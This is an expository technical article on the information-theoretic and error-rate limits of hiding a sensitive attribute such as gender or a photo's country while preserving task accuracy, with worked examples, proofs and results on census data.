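# Formal limits on removing a sensitive attribute while preserving task accuracy

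## What does it mean to remove an attribute and keep a task?

Removing an attribute means altering data, or the features a model computes from it, so that an observer can no longer infer a chosen fact from the result. A lender might want to score applicants on records that do not reveal their sex. Someone posting a photo might want friends to see the house and garden without letting strangers work out where the house is. The altered data must still serve its purpose, which becomes difficult when the hidden fact is statistically related to that purpose. If repayment rates differ between men and women in the lender's records, some of the information that predicts repayment also indicates sex, and removing all information about sex removes that predictive information too.

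Several fields study this problem. In algorithmic fairness it is called fair representation learning, which *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) traces back at least to work by Richard Zemel and colleagues in 2013. Privacy researchers want to share data for one agreed use without revealing health, age or race. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) treats both as cases of a single problem, along with domain adaptation, where the attribute to remove is the origin of the data, such as which hospital took a scan. Its limits, like the others in this field, hold for any possible method of altering the data.

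### From input to prediction

The problem has four variables:

- X, the input, is the original data, such as a census record or a photo.
- Y, the target, is what the task asks the system to predict.
- A, the sensitive attribute, is what nobody should be able to infer.
- Z, the representation, is the transformed data or features that people release or use in place of X.

A function g turns the input into the representation, Z = g(X), and a classifier h turns the representation into a prediction, Ŷ. Zhao and Gordon write this as a chain, X → Z → Ŷ. Each step uses only the output of the previous step and, if the step is random, noise that is independent of everything else. An ordinary classifier also fits this scheme, with a g that leaves X unchanged. An observer who wants to infer A also starts from Z, and so has access to all the information that g keeps for the classifier.

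### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The obvious choice of g deletes A and leaves the rest, for example by dropping the gender column from a table or stripping the GPS tag from a photo file. Fairness researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". It fails whenever the remaining features carry the same information. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the example of a table that still contains names, which can correlate strongly with gender or ethnicity, so an algorithm can in effect rebuild the missing column. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* about a shopper who shares her purchase history but wants to keep her age private.

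Other features can still reveal a deleted attribute, which is usually called redundant encoding. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that its owner is gay, and cited an informal study that predicted a man's orientation from the stated preferences of his male friends. Such an encoding can have an effect even if nobody is aware of it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, lists geographic location among the features that stand in for demographic ones, so location is both something people want to hide and a clue to other attributes. Deletion has a separate legal use, because it avoids decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute, but it restricts what goes into the algorithm, not what someone can infer.

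For photos, the GPS tag is the equivalent of the column. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, with no metadata, famous landmarks or direct location indicators. They had commercial AI models look for clues and narrow down the location in stages. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the photos within 1 km of the true spot and 58.48% within 25 km, for about 17 cents a photo. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example of redundant encoding in a single picture. A model located a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, mainly from a Tiffany & Co. storefront. When the researchers edited the storefront out, the model used other details and gave the same answer.

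Any measure of how much an observer can infer has to allow for what the observer could have guessed without looking. Shi and colleagues also report that GPT-5, from OpenAI, named the right country for 98.84% of the unedited photos in a benchmark called Doxing. But they describe that benchmark as limited to California, so answering "United States" every time would always be right. The model's 32.16% accuracy at city level is better evidence of what it can infer from the photos.

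### A running example

Suppose that photos come in equal numbers from two countries. The task is to predict Y, whether the roof in the photo is tiled, and the attribute to remove is A, the country. The roof is tiled in 80% of the photos from Country 1 and 20% of those from Country 0. Both Y and A can be determined from the original photo without error. Zhao, Dan and colleagues make the same assumption in their analysis of classification, so that any failure comes from the representation and not from an uninformative input.

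The difference between the two shares, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, is the base-rate gap, Δ. The example works the same way with two groups of loan applicants in place of the countries and repayment in place of the tiles.

### Measuring what a variable reveals

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over those values. Half of the photos show tiled roofs, so the roof has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. Once the country is known, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.8·log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2·log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.722 bits. This is the conditional entropy of the roof given the country, H(Y|A).

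Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. Here, I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. It is symmetric, so seeing the roof reduces uncertainty about the country by the same amount as knowing the country reduces uncertainty about the roof. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* derive the general formula for a fair yes/no variable and a noisy copy that is wrong with probability δ. The copy carries 1 − h(δ) bits about the original, where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The roof is a noisy copy of the country with δ = 0.2. The most important quantity below is the leak, I(A;Z), which is the information about the sensitive attribute that the representation still contains.

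The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The roof distributions of Country 1 and Country 0 are 0.6 apart, because "tiled" has probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. For a yes/no target, the distance between the two groups' target distributions equals the base-rate gap.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues define an observer's inference advantage as the difference between how often the observer answers "group 1" for members of group 1 and how often for members of group 0. An observer who sees only roofs and answers "Country 1" for every tiled one has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and no other rule does better. The best advantage that any rule on Z can achieve equals the total variation distance between the representations of the two groups. Unlike accuracy, the advantage doesn't increase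 when an observer simply guesses the bigger group. If 95% of the photos came from Country 1, always answering "Country 1" would be right 95% of the time but have an advantage of zero.

The last tool is the data processing inequality, I(A;Ŷ) ≤ I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;X), which means that processing X into Z, or Z into Ŷ, cannot add information about A. To prove it, note that the information X and Z jointly carry about A equals both I(A;X) + I(A;Z|X) and I(A;Z) + I(A;X|Z), where the bar means "given". I(A;Z|X) is zero, because once X is known, Z adds only noise. I(A;X|Z) cannot be negative, so I(A;Z) is at most I(A;X). The same argument covers the step from Z to the prediction.

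Suppose g passes on only a roof label and flips it at random in 10% of photos. The label then matches the country 74% of the time instead of 80%, and the leak falls from 0.278 to about 0.173 bits. No analysis of the noisy labels can recover the lost information.

The inequality assumes that, given Z, the adversary has no further information that depends on A. Zhao, Tian and colleagues state this condition, which is a strong one. Let A and K be independent fair coins, and let M equal A when K is heads and the opposite of A when K is tails. M by itself is independent of A, but anyone who also holds K can recover A from M without error. Similarly, even if a photo by itself hid its location, someone who also had the owner's account details could work it out if those details played the role of K. Xu and colleagues accordingly exclude IP addresses and account metadata from the threat they study.

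### What "removed" can mean

Papers on the subject use "removed" for at least three different conditions.

Exact removal means that Z is statistically independent of A. The leak is then zero, and someone who sees Z can predict A no better than someone who knows only A's overall frequencies.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that the prediction Ŷ is independent of the sensitive attribute A. For yes/no predictions, both groups get a "yes" at the same rate.

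Some papers treat A as removed when a probe, a classifier trained to predict A from Z, fails to do so.

Exact removal implies the other two. Z then carries no information about A, so by the data processing inequality, neither does a prediction computed from Z. The same holds for a probe's answer, which is also computed from Z. Zhao, Tian and colleagues state as a proposition that if the leak is zero, the inference advantage is zero for every class of observers.

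The converse does not hold. A classifier that answers "tiled" for every photo satisfies demographic parity perfectly, as Zhao and Gordon note of constant predictors in general, even if Z is the unaltered photo, including its road signs. Parity is a property of one classifier's output, so it is enough when a company publishes only its predictions, but not when the company gives Z to somebody else, who can train a different classifier on it.

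Failure of a probe is weaker still, because it depends on which probe is used. Suppose the representation in the coin example contains both M and K. A probe that reads only one of them at a time learns nothing about A, since each is independent of A. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, also fails. Neither coin correlates with A, so the best weights are zero and the predicted probability is always one half. But a probe that uses K to check whether M needs flipping gets A right every time. The representation therefore contains all the information about A, though a researcher who tried only logistic regression would report that it contained none. A classifier for some other task might still use the combination of M and K, so a failed probe does not guarantee demographic parity either.

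The gap matters in practice because many methods train g against this kind of adversary. In adversarial training, a discriminator network is trained to recover A from Z, while g is trained to prevent this. Zhao and Gordon observe that the procedure can reach only approximate parity because the discriminator has limited capacity.

Another mistake arises when nobody has recorded A, and practitioners often remove a best guess computed from X instead. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that independence from the best guess does not imply independence from the attribute. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two types of input, and 60% of people with one type and 90% of people with the other belong to group 1. The best guess is then "group 1" for everybody. A constant is independent of everything, so a score that separates the two types is independent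 of the guess, even though it is correlated with group membership.

Even exact removal covers only the attribute that someone specified. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser whose ad reaches HIV-positive people at the same rate as the rest of the population, so that seeing the ad reveals nothing about HIV status. But the advertiser can still target people with AIDS within the HIV-positive group, so a person with AIDS may be far more likely to see the ad than a random member of the public. They concluded that statistical parity is not a good way to hide sensitive information in targeted advertising. Similarly, a representation of photos could be independent of the country and still separate capital cities from villages.

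### What "useful" can mean

A representation may be useful for one named target or for the input as a whole. In the roof example, a Z consisting of the single word "tiled" or "untiled" is perfect for the roof task, with I(Y;Z) at its maximum of 1 bit, but worthless for counting the cars in the street. Usefulness in the broad sense is I(X;Z), information about the entire input. Keeping I(X;Z) high while keeping the leak small is a different problem, called the privacy funnel. Both problems differ from the information bottleneck, an older method for finding a Z with much information about Y and little about X. Its goal is compression and, as Zhao, Dan and colleagues point out, there is no attribute to hide.

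Once the target is fixed, we must choose how to score predictions. Zero-one accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right. Log-loss, also called cross-entropy, applies to a classifier that states probabilities. If the classifier gave probability q to the true outcome, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits, which is larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. The lowest average log-loss achievable from Z is exactly H(Y|Z), and a classifier achieves it by stating the true probability of Y given Z. Since H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z), a limit on the information Z carries about the target is also a limit on log-loss. When the target is continuous and the score is squared error, Zhao, Dan and colleagues use the share of the target's variance that Z explains in the same role.

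Accuracy tracks information less closely than log-loss does. Suppose one representation of the roof photos always makes one of the two answers 80% likely, though which answer varies by photo. The best classifier is right 80% of the time, and its log-loss is 0.722 bits. A second representation determines the answer for 60% of photos and leaves the other 40% at even odds. Its best classifier is also right 80% of the time, on all of the 60% and half of the rest, but its log-loss is only 0.4 bits. The second representation holds more than twice as much information about roofs, 0.6 bits against 0.278, with no gain in accuracy. A theorem about lost information therefore needs a second step before it yields a claim about lost accuracy. Theorists and practitioners still tend to favour log-loss, partly because, as Zhao, Tian and colleagues note, minimising the zero-one error directly is computationally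 intractable even for linear classifiers.

### The question for the roofs

Zhao, Dan and colleagues plot each representation as a point on a plane, with information about the target on the horizontal axis and the leak on the vertical one. For the roof photos, releasing a blank image puts Z at (0, 0), because it contains no information about the roof or the country. The original photo is at (1, 1). The ideal would be (1, 0), with one bit about the roof and none about the country.

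No representation can reach that corner, because whether a roof is tiled carries 0.278 bits of information about the country. By the data processing inequality, any Z that identifies every roof correctly leaks at least that much. Removing all information about the country therefore makes some roofs harder to classify. A classifier can tell tiled roofs from untiled ones with 50% accuracy from a blank image and 100% accuracy from the full photo. The question is how accurate it can be when the representation must hide the country.

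## How many errors does removal force when groups differ in the target?

Zhao and Gordon answered this question for a yes/no target and two groups. Write Err₀ for the share of group 0 whose target the classifier gets wrong, and Err₁ for the same share of group 1. Their theorem is that if the prediction satisfies demographic parity, then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ.

The inequality holds for every g and h, however complex, and requires no information about the data except the base-rate gap. In the longer 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon compare it to an uncertainty principle.

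The theorem is about parity, but it also covers exact removal, since exact removal implies parity. For a single target, the two conditions have the same lowest error, because one could release only the prediction of any classifier that satisfies parity as Z, and that Z would be independent of A.

### The proof

Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates of the two groups, and p₀ and p₁ the shares of each group that the classifier labels "yes".

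A group's error rate is at least the distance between its b and its p. Suppose that 80% of the roofs in a country are tiled and a classifier answers "tiled" for only 50%. Even if all those answers are right, the classifier has missed tiles on 30% of the roofs. The error rate is the average of |Y − Ŷ|, and the average of an absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, which here is |b − p|. For yes/no variables, |b − p| is also the total variation distance between the distributions of the true and predicted targets.

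Distances obey the triangle inequality, so going straight from b₀ to b₁ is never longer than going by way of p₀ and p₁:

|b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − p₀| + |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − b₁|.

The left side is Δ. On the right, parity makes p₀ equal to p₁, so the middle term is zero, and the outer terms are at most Err₀ and Err₁. This proves the theorem.

Under any classifier that satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least Δ, so at least one group has an error rate of Δ/2 or more. When the target is independent of the attribute, Δ is 0 and the theorem does not force any errors. When the target coincides with the attribute, Δ is 1, and a classifier that always predicts "yes" misclassifies everyone in one group and no one in the other.

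### The answer for the roofs

In the running example, Δ is 0.6. Each country contributes half the photos, so the overall error is the average of the two error rates, which is at least 0.3. Hiding the country therefore lowers the best possible accuracy from 100% to at most 70%.

A simple relabelling reaches 70% accuracy. In Country 1, where 80 of every 100 roofs are tiled, it changes the correct label to "untiled" for 30 of those 80, chosen at random. In Country 0, where 80 of every 100 roofs are untiled, it changes the correct label to "tiled" for 30 of those 80, also chosen at random. Half the roofs in each country are then labelled "tiled", so the label is independent of the country, and 30% of the labels in each country are wrong.

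The errors could also all fall on one country. If g leaves Country 1's labels correct and relabels 60 of every 80 untiled roofs in Country 0 as tiled, both countries have 80% "tiled" labels. The error rates are then 0% and 60%, which again add up to 0.6. If each country supplies half the photos, the overall accuracy is the same however the errors are divided. But if 95% of the photos came from Country 1, the overall error would be only 3%, with 60% of Country 0's roofs still wrong. Zhao and Gordon look at the sum of the group error rates because the overall error can be small even when a minority's error rate is large.

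Removing an attribute with as few errors as possible can require using that attribute as an input. Both relabellings use the country. If g's only input were whether a roof is tiled, it would have to treat tiled roofs the same way in both countries. The only labels independent of the country would then be those that ignore the roof, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

### When some of the attribute remains

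If a parity gap |p₀ − p₁| remains, the middle term of the triangle inequality does not vanish, and the proof gives

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ − |p₀ − p₁|.

A similar bound applies to a representation Z that other people will use. The parity gap of any classifier on Z is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is also an observer's best advantage in inferring the group from Z. The joint error, the sum of the two groups' error rates, is therefore at least Δ minus that distance.

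The way g alters the label affects the error, even when an observer's advantage stays the same. The noisy roof label from the previous section, which g flips at random in 10% of photos, is "tiled" for 74% of Country 1 and 26% of Country 0. The observer's advantage is therefore 0.48 and the floor on the joint error is 0.12, but the actual joint error is 0.20. Suppose that g instead relabels only 6 of every 80 tiled roofs in Country 1 and 6 of every 80 untiled roofs in Country 0. The percentages labelled "tiled" and the observer's advantage don't change, but the error rate in each country falls to 6%, so the joint error equals the floor and accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. With this kind of relabelling, accuracy rises by five percentage points for every extra 0.1 of advantage that the owner tolerates, up to 100% at an advantage of 0.6.

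Zhao and Gordon also prove versions with two other distances. The easier one to interpret is the Jensen–Shannon distance, whose square is the number of bits that one draw reveals about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. If the targets' distance is larger than the representations' distance, the joint error is at least half the square of the difference between them. For the roofs under exact removal this gives 0.278/2 = 0.139, far below 0.6. The Jensen–Shannon bound can still help when the base rates are lopsided. Suppose the base rates are 40% and 0%, and a yes/no Z is "yes" for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. The total variation floor is then 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which allows perfect prediction, but the Jensen–Shannon floor is about 0.01, which rules it out.

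Zhao, Tian and colleagues proved a related bound for information obfuscation, the privacy version of the problem. They replace the representations' distance with the square root of the adversary's advantage, and the joint error is then at least

½ · (d − √advantage)²,

where d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups' targets. The bound applies only while the advantage is at most d². It is never stronger than Δ minus the advantage, because d² is at most Δ and ½(d − √advantage)² is at most d² − advantage. Neither bound depends on the sizes of the groups. The authors count this as a merit, since I(A;Y) approaches zero when one group is very small, however different the two groups are.

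Their other theorem is about the adversary's errors instead of the classifier's. Suppose an adversary guesses A from Z and is wrong with probability e. For someone who has the guess, the only remaining uncertainty about A is whether the guess is right, which is at most h(e) bits. And by the data processing inequality, the guess leaves at least as much uncertainty about A as Z does. So h(e) ≥ H(A|Z), where H(A|Z) is H(A) minus the leak. Solving approximately for e gives the form in which Zhao, Tian and colleagues state the result:

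e ≥ H(A|Z) / (2·log₂(6/H(A|Z))).

If Z is the correct roof label, H(A|Z) is 0.722 bits. The exact inequality then gives an error of at least 20%, which is the error rate of an observer who guesses "Country 1" for every tiled roof. The approximate formula gives only 11.8%. Under exact removal with equal groups, the exact inequality gives 50% and the approximate formula gives 19%. The approximate formula therefore gives a valid lower bound but considerably understates how well Z hides the attribute.

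H(A|Z) is unknown in practice, so the experiments used the log-loss of the best adversary trained. Any adversary's average log-loss on new data is at least H(A|Z), so this substitution can overstate the floor, and a stronger adversary might do better than the computed guarantee.

### More classes, more groups and numerical targets

The proof extends to more than two classes if total variation distance replaces the difference in rates. If the target falls in some set of classes more often than the prediction does, the excess can come only from cases where the two differ, so a group's error rate is at least the total variation distance between the distributions of its true and predicted targets. With more than two groups, the theorem applies to each pair, and averaging over the pairs shows that the groups' mean error rate is at least half the mean distance between two groups' target distributions.

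But the pairwise bound can be lower than the error rate that removal forces. Suppose there are three countries and three roofing materials, and each country uses its own material for 80% of roofs and each of the others for 10%. Any two countries' targets are 0.7 apart, so the pairwise bound puts the mean error rate at 35% or more. The true minimum is about 47%. If the predictions are independent of the country, each material has the same share of predictions everywhere, and the three shares add up to 1. The local materials' true shares add up to 2.4. Each country's error rate is at least its local material's true share minus that material's predicted share, so the three error rates add up to at least 1.4 and their mean is at least 1.4/3. Relabelling just enough roofs to give each material a third of the labels in every country achieves this minimum.

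Finding the exact minimum error means finding a barycentre, a distribution of predictions that is as close as possible to all the groups at once. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Postprocessing* notes that earlier work on the exact trade-off covered only special cases, such as two groups, yes/no labels or data without noise. The paper solves this problem for any number of groups and classes, with noisy data, provided the classifier may use A and randomise.

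For numerical targets, Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one must move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. If the prediction is independent of A, the two groups' mean absolute errors add up to at least this distance, and therefore to at least the difference between the groups' mean targets. Suppose buildings average 12 metres in height in one country and 8 metres in the other. The mean absolute errors of any height estimate that is independent of the country then add up to at least 4 metres. The mean squared errors add up to at least half the squared difference in means, here 8 square metres. If heights in the two countries differ only by a constant shift, an estimator can reach both lower bounds by predicting 2 metres too low for every building in the first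 country and 2 metres too high for every building in the second.

### What happened on census data

Zhao and Gordon tested the theory in 2019 on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from the 1994 US census. It has 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The target is whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so Δ is 0.197.

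They trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict income. The debiased versions used adversarial training, with the last hidden layer as Z. The adversarial weight sets how much the network is penalized when the adversary succeeds. The table gives their results, and its last column is Δ minus the measured parity gap.

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Joint error | Parity gap | Floor on joint error |
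|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

As the weight rises to 50, the parity gap shrinks from 0.189 to 0.028, the overall error grows from 0.157 to 0.201, and the joint error grows from 0.275 to 0.360. Zhao and Gordon correctly conclude that the results are consistent with their theory, since no joint error is below its lower bound. But the theorem does not explain the increase in error. Even perfect parity requires a joint error of only 0.197, and the network's joint error was already 0.275 before any debiasing. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier that satisfies parity on this data with no loss of accuracy.

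The theorem sets a minimum for the errors that remain after removal, including those the classifier was already making. In the roof example, every error after removal is new, because the original photo allows perfect accuracy. Income is harder to predict from a census record, so some of the errors after removal may have been there before. The theorem guarantees a rise in the joint error only when Δ exceeds the joint error before removal.

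The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the measured loss comes from the training method. Between weights 5 and 50, the parity gap falls by 0.004 and the floor rises by the same amount, but the joint error rises by 0.065. Some of this increase might come from hiding gender more thoroughly in the hidden layer, which the parity gap of a single classifier does not measure, but hiding it completely would raise the floor only to 0.197. For comparison, a classifier that predicts "under $50,000" for everybody hides gender perfectly, and its overall error would be about 0.246, given the base rates and a 67.3% share of men. At weight 50, the network's error was about halfway between its original value and 0.246.

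In a regression experiment on law school records, Zhao found almost no loss of accuracy. Stronger regularisation reduced the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions from 0.296 to 0.048, while the overall error rose from 0.034 to 0.035. At a moderate setting the error fell to 0.030, which he tentatively attributes to a side effect of how he constrained the network's weights.

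### The exact cost

The accuracy a particular task must lose depends on more than the base rates. In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) looked for the best accuracy possible at a given level of fairness. In the 2017 version, *The cost of fairness in classification*, they derived both the best classifier and the accuracy it loses from two functions of the input x. These are q(x), the probability that the target is "yes", and r(x), the probability that x belongs to group 1.

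Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier answers "yes" whenever q(x) is above ½. Reversing its answer for an input x raises the chance of an error there by |2q(x) − 1|. A reversal is free if the two answers are equally likely and costs a full error if the target is certain. The cheapest way to reduce the parity gap is therefore to reverse answers where the target is uncertain and the input is strongly typical of one group. For the parity gap, Menon and Williamson's optimal rule is to answer "yes" when

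q(x) − ½ > λ · (r(x) − P(A = 1)),

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. If "yes" is more common in group 1, λ is positive, and inputs that look like group 1 need a higher probability to get a "yes". Where the two sides are equal, the classifier may answer either way, at random if necessary. The accuracy lost is the average of |2q(x) − 1| over all inputs, counting only those whose answers changed.

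For the roofs, the rule gives the same relabelling as before. With a full photo as input, q and r are each 0 or 1. At λ = 1 the two sides are equal only for the tiled roofs of Country 1 and the untiled roofs of Country 0. Reversing 30 of every 80 of them brings the parity gap to zero. Each reversal adds a full error, so accuracy falls by 30 points. If the input shows only whether the roof is tiled, r(x) is 0.8 or 0.2 and the same calculation gives a loss of 50 points. Zhao and Gordon's floor is the same in both cases because Δ is the same.

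Menon and Williamson define the fairness frontier as the smallest loss of accuracy needed to reach each level of fairness. They prove that this loss is zero as long as the unconstrained classifier already satisfies the constraint. Beyond that point, they prove that the frontier is convex when they measure fairness by the parity gap, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In one of their examples, the input determines the target, every reversed decision reduces accuracy by the same amount, and the frontier rises in a straight line. In another, the probability of a "yes" varies smoothly with the input, so the first reversals barely reduce accuracy and the frontier starts flat and steepens.

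They also turned the rule into a method that estimates q and r with two separate models, for example by logistic regression, and combines them, so changing λ requires no retraining. On a German credit dataset, with being over 25 as the sensitive attribute, the method was generally competitive with an existing one and made fewer errors at the strictest fairness levels. But the exact increase in errors is only as reliable as the estimates of q and r, whereas anyone with labelled records can calculate Δ by counting.

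Several later papers extend the analysis. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the most accurate classifiers for any permitted parity gap, including for attributes with more than two values. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen connect the problem to regression. They show that if the classifier may use A, the most accurate classifier under parity estimates the probability of a "yes" with a regression whose output is independent of A, and answers "yes" when the estimate is above ½.

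In the roof example, the regression with the lowest squared error outputs 1 for 20% of the roofs in each country, ½ for 60% and 0 for 20%. Answering "tiled" only when the output is above ½ makes no errors in Country 0 but misses 60 of the 80 tiled roofs in every 100 in Country 1, so overall accuracy is 70%. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best classifier still adjusts the threshold for each input when there are several attributes to protect. This classifier can also be trained directly, by minimising a loss that weights mistakes differently for different inputs.

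## How much information about the target can survive exact removal?

Representations that allow the same accuracy can hold different amounts of information about the target, so counting errors can understate the loss from removal. A limit on I(Y;Z) accounts for the information lost, because each bit about the target that removal destroys raises the best achievable log-loss by one bit.

### A bound for any number of classes

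Suppose that X determines A, as a photo determines its country in the running example, and that Z is independent of A. The information that Z carries about Y and A together splits into I(A;Z) + I(Y;Z|A). The leak I(A;Z) is zero, and Z cannot carry more information about Y alone than about the pair, so I(Y;Z) is at most I(Y;Z|A). Within each group, g still computes Z from X, so by the data processing inequality I(Y;Z|A) is at most I(X;Y|A). Finally, X and A together carry no more information about Y than X does by itself, so I(X;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(X;Y|A). In one line:

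I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z|A) ≤ I(X;Y|A) = I(X;Y) − I(A;Y).

Exact removal therefore destroys at least I(A;Y) bits about the target, however many classes or groups there are. This holds even if the input X determines neither the target Y nor A, as long as A adds nothing about Y once X is known. If Z still leaks information about A, the same steps give I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) − I(A;Y) + I(A;Z), so each leaked bit raises the upper bound on I(Y;Z) by one bit.

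For the roofs, I(X;Y) is 1 bit and I(A;Y) is 0.278 bits, so at most 0.722 bits can survive, but the true maximum is lower. With exact removal, I(Y;Z|A) exceeds I(Y;Z) by I(A;Z|Y), the information that Z gives about A to someone who already knows Y. A representation can therefore reach 0.722 bits only if it reveals nothing about the country even to someone who has seen the roof.

This difficulty disappears when the target is the whole input, because someone who knows X learns nothing more from Z. The bound then becomes I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|A). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives this version and constructs representations that reach it when the groups' input distributions are identical up to a renaming of the inputs. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, two from each group. If g pairs each input from one group with one from the other and outputs only the pair's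 label, Z contains 1 of the 2 bits about X and none about A. The paper leaves open which representation is best when the groups' distributions differ by more than a renaming.

### The exact answer for a yes/no target

Zhao, Dan and colleagues found the maximum when Y and A are both yes/no variables and X determines both of them. The most information about the target that can survive exact removal is

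H(Y) − Δ·H(A).

If A and Y are the same variable, Δ is 1 and H(A) equals H(Y), so no information about Y survives. If A and Y are independent, Δ is 0 and all of H(Y) survives, because g can release Y.

The proof starts by refining Z until Z and A together determine Y. Zhao, Dan and colleagues show that, in theory, adding randomness to Z can always achieve this without making Z dependent on A or lowering its information about Y. Each value of Z then belongs to one of four types: the target Y is "yes" in both groups, "no" in both, "yes" only in group 1, or "yes" only in group 0. Because Z is independent of A, each type makes up the same share of both groups.

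Let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate. The "yes in both" values contribute equally to the two base rates, so the share of "yes only in group 1" values must exceed the share of "yes only in group 0" values by Δ, and is therefore at least Δ. Someone who sees a "yes only in group 1" value is exactly as uncertain about the target Y as about the group, with H(A) bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty about Y is thus at least Δ·H(A), with equality when no value is of the type "yes only in group 0".

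The loss depends on the sizes of the groups, unlike the floor on the joint error. With equal groups and Δ = 0.6, the loss is 0.6 bits. If 95% of the photos came from Country 1, H(A) would be 0.286 bits and the loss would be 0.172 bits. Most of the mistakes can then be in the smaller group, as with the overall error in the previous section.

### The best representation for the roofs

The proof also shows how to build the best representation. For the roofs, it has three values, "tiled", "not tiled" and "ambiguous", and each value is as common in one country as in the other.

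| Released value | Per 100 photos from Country 1 | Per 100 photos from Country 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "tiled" | 20 tiled roofs | 20 tiled roofs |
| "ambiguous" | 60 tiled roofs | 60 untiled roofs |
| "not tiled" | 20 untiled roofs | 20 untiled roofs |

In Country 1, g labels a random 60 of every 80 tiled roofs ambiguous, and in Country 0 it labels a random 60 of every 80 untiled roofs ambiguous. Z then reveals nothing about the country. It identifies the roof type with certainty for 40% of photos, and for the other 60% the two types remain equally likely. Z therefore holds 0.4 bits about the roof type. The 0.6 bits lost are more than twice the 0.278 bits that roof type and country share.

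A classifier that uses this Z is right on the 40% and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 70%. The relabelling from the previous section also reaches 70%, the highest accuracy possible under exact removal, but the relabelled roof carries only 0.119 bits of information about the true one. The two are equally good for someone who only needs a yes/no answer, but the three-valued Z is better for someone who needs reliable probabilities or can send the ambiguous cases to a human.

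A person who knows the country can tell from Z whether each roof is tiled, because ambiguous roofs are always tiled in Country 1 and never in Country 0. Z hides the country only from people who don't already know whether the roof is tiled. Someone who sees the word "ambiguous" and learns from another source that the roof is tiled knows that the photo comes from Country 1.

### Hiding the attribute requires detecting it

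To build this representation, g must identify the country in each photo, as it must for the relabellings in the previous section. If g's only input is whether the roof is tiled, no information about the roof survives.

Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, worked out how much information about the target can survive when the encoder g sees only the target and the target may have more than two values. Each released value of Z must leave the attribute's distribution unchanged. The target distributions that meet this requirement form a region with flat sides, and the best Z uses only the corners of that region. A linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, then finds how often to use each corner. Some information about the target always survives if the target has more values than the attribute.

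One of their examples has a target with four values and an attribute with two. The target's entropy is 1.75 bits, and the best Z that g can compute from the target alone keeps 0.906 bits. Extending the formula of Zhao, Dan and colleagues shows how much an encoder gains by also seeing A. With two groups and any number of classes, the values of Z for which the groups have different targets must have a total probability of at least the total variation distance between the groups' target distributions. Replacing Δ in the formula with that distance gives the exact maximum. Here the distance is 0.358, so an encoder that sees both variables can keep up to 1.39 bits, compared with the 1.62 bits allowed by the general bound.

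With more than two groups, the gap between the general bound and the true maximum can be even larger. In the earlier example with three roofing materials, where each country uses its own material for 80% of roofs, the general bound is 0.922 of the target's 1.585 bits. The best representation identifies each material in 10% of every country's photos and marks the other 70% as ambiguous, so it keeps only 0.3·log₂3, or 0.475 bits.

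### The information plane

Zhao, Dan and colleagues plot I(Y;Z) against the leak and call this plot the information plane. For the roofs, the best representation under exact removal is at (0.4, 0), where I(Y;Z) is 0.4 and the leak is zero.

At the other end of the trade-off, Z keeps all the information about Y. By the data processing inequality, such a Z leaks at least I(A;Y) about A, and releasing Y alone leaks exactly that much. For the roofs, this is the point (1, 0.278). The 0.278 bits revealed about the country are fewer than the 0.6 bits lost about the roof when the country is hidden completely.

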